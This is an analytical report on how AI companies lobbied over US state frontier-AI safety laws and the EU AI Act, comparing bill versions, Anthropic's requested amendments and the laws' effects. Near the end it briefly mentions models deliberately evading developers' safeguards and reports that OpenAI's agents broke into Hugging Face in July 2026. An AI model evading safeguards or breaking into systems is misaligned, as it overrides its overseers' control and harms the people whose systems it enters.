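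OpenAI's stated position conflicts with campaign spending that its president, Brockman, helped fund. By the day of the Bores primary, the company's policy agenda supported the RAISE Act, the law that Leading the Future used against Bores. Brockman and OpenAI may simply have disagreed, or OpenAI may have benefited from having both a public position that appealed to voters and a well-funded group that served its interests. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation". Brockman has said that supporting AI doesn't mean opposing regulation.

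Brockman also signed the White House accord for OpenAI in September, so he is not an ordinary private donor. But the employees who objected to his gift also had a financial interest in the company, and many own shares. If owning part of OpenAI determined a person's view of regulation, they should have welcomed the gift. Their objections suggest that beliefs divided people within the company and could change what one of its leaders did with his money.

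### Where rivals joined forces

Leading the Future is the largest proven case of pooled political money in AI. Its main donors, an investor in OpenAI and OpenAI's president, agreed to share a fund with a stated aim, but their interests already overlapped. Google and Meta are a clearer case of rival companies acting together, since both fund a committee focused on California legislative elections. That committee may have as much to do with social media as with frontier AI, because both companies have challenged a California law that restricts children's social media feeds.

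Both cases suggest that the AI industry is politically divided. It spent over $20 million on opposing sides of the race for one Manhattan seat. Nearly every company in the industry stood to save money under federal preemption, but one leading developer helped finance the opposition to it.

The industry's money did narrow the range of policies that had wealthy backers, so a weaker version of the single-bloc account is more plausible. Both networks are enthusiastic about AI, and technology money funds most of their work. Public First wants developers to meet stricter standards, not to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and dozens of cities voted to restrict data centres, but neither network campaigned for similar measures.

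OpenAI and Anthropic have moved closer together on federal law, but they still disagree over the details of specific bills. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that they had similar prescriptions for Washington but supported different versions of a Massachusetts safety bill. Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue. OpenAI endorsed a later, less strict version. The companies may also have disagreed over the details of the Senate proposal that Lehane praised. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. That account is second-hand and does not explain the disagreements, but if it is correct, a rival's objections delayed a federal bill that OpenAI wanted.

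## What lobbying changed in the safety laws

Legislators amended each of the state safety bills after AI companies or their trade associations complained, so comparing the versions of each bill is the best way to see what lobbying may have changed. The governor vetoed the most demanding bill, California's SB 1047. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 were less demanding and became law. OpenAI and Anthropic had backed rival bills in Illinois that spring, but both supported SB 315.

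### What the bills required

The table compares the version of SB 1047 that Governor Newsom vetoed with the three laws that governors signed. It draws mainly on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All four texts concern models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

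| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | State could sue for damages | Fines only | Fines only | Fines only |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Before training | Safety plan, security measures, ability to shut the model down | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Before release | Test the model; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report | Publish a report | Publish a report |
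| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main duties apply to | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

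DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar apart from the Illinois audit. Sources disagree on whether New York also requires an audit. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, but Latham & Watkins found no comparable duty there.

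### How Anthropic's requests fared

Early versions of SB 1047 would have created a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' annual certifications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Developers would have certified their compliance under penalty of perjury. Anthropic's July 2024 letter lists the changes the company wanted one by one, which makes it unusually useful for tracing influence. The table compares the company's main requests with the final bill.

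| Request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, though an existing agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove perjury | Accepted |
| Remove rules on the pricing of computing power and models | Accepted |
| Have courts consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Accepted |
| Cover a company that adapts someone else's model only if it spends at least $10 million, or 10% of the original cost if that is more | Mostly accepted, with a $10 million threshold |
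| Stop the state from suing over the content of a plan before any harm occurs | Partly accepted: fines required harm or imminent danger, but the attorney general could seek a court order earlier |
| Limit whistleblower rules to developers' own employees | Partly accepted: the rules for contractors became simpler |
| Drop identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power | Refused |
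| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Refused |
| Remove a catch-all category from the definition of serious harm | Refused |

Anthropic got all or most of what it asked for on five of these ten points and something on two more. This roughly matches its own estimate that the amended bill was halfway between the original and its proposal. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, acknowledged that the amendments reflected many of the industry's concerns (Fortune, 2024).

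Other people wanted some of the same changes. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, credits feedback from start-ups and larger companies for the removal of the pricing rules. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, so he had a reason to present Wiener as open to criticism.

A few of the August amendments made the bill stricter. They let a state agency issue binding rules for auditors and introduced fines for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. The bill had excused developers when a model helped someone cause harm with publicly available information. Calvin explains that the amended version limited this exception to information an ordinary person could reasonably find. A developer whose model assembled a weapon recipe from obscure virology papers could no longer rely on the exception.

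### The veto and the bill that followed

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom said the bill regulated large models even when people used them for "the most basic functions". He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He added that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous (Courthouse News Service).

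Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not explain why he signed SB 53 a year later. Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers only the largest models, regardless of how people use them, and its main duties apply to fewer developers than SB 1047's would have. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found it hard to reconcile the governor's call for mandatory safety protocols with his veto of a bill that mainly required them. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

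Newsom followed through on his request for more analysis. On the day of the veto, he announced that he was working on guardrails with the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and other experts, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) notes that Li had lobbied against SB 1047, yet the principles in her group's draft report closely resembled the bill's final version. The group emphasized transparency and incident reporting.

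SB 53 began in early 2025 mainly as a bill to protect whistleblowers. Wiener added the transparency requirements in July, after the experts had published their final report, and summarized the new text's approach to developers' responsibility for harm as "No liability." That draft also gave developers 15 days to report incidents, a deadline Anthropic had requested without success a year earlier.

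Later amendments strengthened the bill in some ways and weakened it in others. The July draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the final law lowered the number of casualties to 50. Legislators removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. The state's technology department can now recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. Legislators also introduced the $500 million revenue threshold and kept it even though the trade associations objected to basing coverage on a developer's size.

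In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework.

### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act changed more after the legislature passed it than before. New York's governor can negotiate amendments as a condition of signing a bill, and Kathy Hochul used this power to bring the act closer to SB 53. The version the legislature passed prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Its fines, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, matched what SB 1047 would have imposed for a model trained with $100 million of computing.

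The amended act has no such prohibition, uses SB 53's revenue threshold and cuts the fines by 90%. Anthropic's Jack Clark had publicly complained about the fines. The act keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Hochul said the law built on California's and gave the two states a common standard while the federal government failed to act.

OpenAI wanted the states to align their laws. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who works on the company's policy team, told Illinois senators in April 2026 that Illinois, California and New York could together create "a de facto national direction of travel" (Dougherty). State lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market.

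Amendments to the Illinois bill clarified who could carry out audits, what the audits should examine and how auditors should protect confidential information. The Daily Herald attributes these changes to concerns raised by Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic, and Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill. Legislators also made clear that private citizens could not sue under the bill, and delayed the audits until 2028.

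The trade association TechNet objected to the audits because auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standards, but legislators kept the audits in the bill. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, he said Congress and the president had failed to pass similar legislation because many of them were "captive to special interests".

### Europe's postponement

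The EU delayed part of its AI Act in 2026. It moved the start date of the duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also gave makers of regulated products that contain AI an extra year, until August 2028.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, wrote to the European Commission asking for a two-year pause on the AI Act. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay, saying that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. The standards were in fact late, so the Commission might have proposed a delay even without the letter.

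The signatories also wanted a pause in the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers. They did not get one.

### Whether the laws copy what developers already did

A common claim is that safety laws end up requiring what the leading companies already do. The table compares SB 53's requirements with what developers were doing before Newsom signed the bill.

| Duty under SB 53 | Earlier practice |
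|---|---|
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta had each published one |
| Publish a report before releasing a model | Common, but some reports came late |
| Report serious incidents to the state | No regular practice |
| Protect whistleblowers and give them an anonymous channel | Uneven |
| Pay a fine for making false statements about safety or breaking a published plan | None |

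The claim is largely right about the safety plans. Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it had already applied its own plan to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish similar plans.

The safety laws added enforcement that had been missing. In August 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that nothing prevented companies from misleading the public about their plans or test results. The laws also gave whistleblowers more protection than employees could previously count on. In its analysis of SB 1047, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a June 2024 open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees complained that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks.

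Where the law matches developers' practices, lobbying may not be the reason. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Newsom's experts had recommended aligning the law with leading safety practices. Legislators with little technical knowledge would probably have started from developers' published plans anyway. Developers may also have published those plans partly because they expected a law.

SB 315 fits the claim less well because it requires annual outside audits, which were not standard practice in the industry. But the auditors will check only whether a developer follows its own plan. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, pointed out that a developer could do everything in its plan and still release something dangerous.

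### Whether the laws keep out small rivals

The main duties in all three states begin at $500 million in annual revenue, so they can hardly keep small companies out of the market. Any large competitive gain from the duties must come at the expense of another big developer or one growing towards the threshold. California also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large group cannot avoid them by operating through a small subsidiary.

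Suppose that plans, reports and an audit cost $8 million a year. A developer with $510 million in revenue would spend 1.6% of it on compliance, almost 80 times the share spent by one with $40 billion (0.02%). The smaller company might delay a few sales to stay below the threshold for another year. But it would not turn down a contract that earned it more than $8 million in profit, and it would already be spending far more than that on training models. The law might slightly slow its growth, but would be unlikely to drive it out of the market.

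A large rival could lose more if it had neglected safety and had to build a safety team from nothing. Even that team would cost little compared with computing power, and established developers would gain customers only if the rival raised its prices or delayed its models. SB 1047 could have affected competition much more, because its liability rules and its ban on unreasonably risky releases could have cost some developers far more than others.

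The exemption in SB 53 is partial. Any company that trains a model above the 10²⁶ threshold has to publish a report before release and report serious incidents, whatever its revenue. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years, and these lighter duties would begin to reach smaller companies. SB 1047 would have avoided this problem because it applied only to models that exceeded a computing threshold and cost more than $100 million, adjusted for inflation.

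Start-ups that adapt existing models had a more immediate worry about SB 1047. The final bill set the $10 million threshold for them in the statute, so no agency could lower it. Lobbying seems to have fixed a real problem for small companies here, though few start-ups would have spent anywhere near $10 million adapting a model.

### Whether a divided industry helped SB 53

Legislators may find it easier to pass a safety law when at least one leading developer supports it, because opponents cannot easily claim that compliance is impossible if a competitor says it can comply. Anthropic gave SB 1047 only guarded approval, and Newsom vetoed the bill. It later endorsed SB 53, which became law.

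The votes do not support this explanation. California's Senate passed SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9 (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Kris Yotam's wiki) and SB 53 by 29 to 8 (*CA SB53*, LegiScan, 2025), so Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 did not noticeably enlarge the majority. Any effect must have been on the governor, who had already read Anthropic's statement that SB 1047 was probably "a feasible compliance burden" and vetoed that bill anyway.

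West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported that SB 1047 had also divided the industry. By 2025, support was stronger, and the opposition was weaker because OpenAI, Google and Meta no longer registered objections of their own.

Several other differences could explain the second bill's success:

- SB 53 asked much less of developers.
- The governor's own experts had recommended much of what it contained.
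- Prominent Democrats had criticised SB 1047 in the weeks before the veto.
- The US Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, and Congress had passed no safety law of its own.

The timing suggests that Anthropic supported the bill at least partly because of its lighter text. The Assembly made its last major amendments on 5 September 2025, according to the California Senate Rules Committee, and Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later.

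In Illinois, a safety bill did at least as well with developers in agreement as other bills had with developers divided. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which passed the House unanimously with only five votes against it in the Senate, even though its audits made it more demanding than SB 53. Two California bills and one in Illinois are too few to separate the effect of industry support from the effects of a bill's content and timing.

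### Why influence is hard to trace

A match between a company's request and an amendment does not prove that the request caused the amendment. The 15-day reporting deadline in SB 53 is one of the clearest apparent signs of Anthropic's lobbying, because the number is arbitrary and Anthropic had proposed it in writing. But Wiener's staff could have taken it from the EU AI Act, which gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report most serious incidents.

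Legislators may also make concessions before anyone asks. After watching companies attack liability for most of the previous year, Wiener left it out of the July 2025 draft of SB 53. A count of the bill's amendments would miss this concession, although it may be lobbying's most important effect on the law.

Suppose a legislator wants a fine of $10 million but expects resistance, and so introduces a bill with a fine of $3 million. Companies then persuade the legislature to lower it to $1 million. The fine falls by $2 million between the bill's two versions, but the industry's opposition has reduced it by $9 million. Another legislator who wants a $1 million fine might propose $3 million to leave room for bargaining. The two versions would look the same as in the first case, but lobbying would have achieved nothing.

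Some requests correct mistakes. SB 1047 originally required developers to describe their tests of a model in detail before they started training it. Anthropic objected that this was impractical when training could take months, and legislators moved the requirement to the point of release. Calvin, who wanted a strong law, agreed that developers might not be able to specify every test in advance. Anthropic had also warned that one passage might accidentally prevent outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it. Fixing such mistakes helps the company and improves the law, so calling it capture would be misleading.

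The veto is even harder to attribute. OpenAI, Google, investors, start-ups, academics and members of Congress had urged changes or a veto, and the governor had his own views on how to regulate a major Californian industry. Removing any one opponent might have made no difference, even if the opposition as a whole was decisive. The lobbying record cannot show what Newsom would have done if nobody had lobbied him.

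### What companies tell regulators in public

Companies can influence rules by supplying evidence as well as by making demands. Tran and colleagues studied public comments to measure how much evidence companies supply, but the comments came from federal consultations rather than the state legislatures that wrote these laws.

All 40 consultations in the study had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The researchers collected 13,698 comments but removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. After also removing duplicates and unreadable files, they analysed the remaining 2,664. They used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against about 100 hand-labelled comments. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared types of commenter,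 controlling for comment length and differences between consultations.

Businesses submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other group. They cited research articles 83% less often than they cited websites. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did.

Commenters often cited their own work, but 38 organisations, about 5% of those in this part of the study, accounted for 55% of such citations. They included civil society groups and universities as well as companies. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues' results show that universities cited their own research most often, at 40% of the works they cited against 16% for businesses, although they write at one point that businesses do so most often.

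The method may understate what companies contribute. The researchers removed research papers and other material attached to comments, so a developer that attached its own technical report and cited little else would appear to offer hardly any evidence. Counting citations also leaves out what a company knows about its own models but has not published, which regulators may find more useful than citations.

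The study by Tran and colleagues does not measure whether comments changed any rule. It cites Alexander Love's work on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. Other research cited in the study found that businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules. A private meeting with a legislator's staff leaves even less evidence than a public comment, so the study probably misses the form of lobbying that mattered most for the state bills.

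### A first step or too little

Supporters of the transparency laws value them for turning developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. Before SB 53, a developer could abandon its safety plan or misdescribe its tests without breaking any law aimed at frontier AI. In California, a developer that does either now risks a fine, and its employees can report it with legal protection. Outsiders can also compare its plan with its competitors' plans. Wisor called the Illinois law "a huge step forward" but argued that outside evaluators should eventually judge whether a model is ready for release.

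Critics who want stronger rules doubt that the laws will change what developers do. The laws don't let states refuse permission to release a model, and each developer writes the plan it must follow. The fines are also small, since a $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion a year. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent danger.

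In August 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that requiring only transparency was not enough, because companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It listed harder incentives, such as stronger liability or regulation through insurance, as one of three essential parts of any framework. SB 53 contains neither, but Anthropic endorsed it a year later. The law is incomplete by Anthropic's earlier standard, though the company may have decided that a modest law was better than none.

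The definition of a reportable incident may also be too narrow. SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and cases in which a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. No injuries were reported when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so whether the incident had to be reported would probably have depended on how officials interpreted the second category.

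The laws make it harder for developers to weaken their safety practices unnoticed. This strengthens the supporters' case if competitive pressure would otherwise have led developers to weaken them. The case is weaker if developers respond by making their plans vaguer, because it is hard to show that a developer has broken a vague commitment. Comparing the plans published before and after the laws took effect would help show which is happening.
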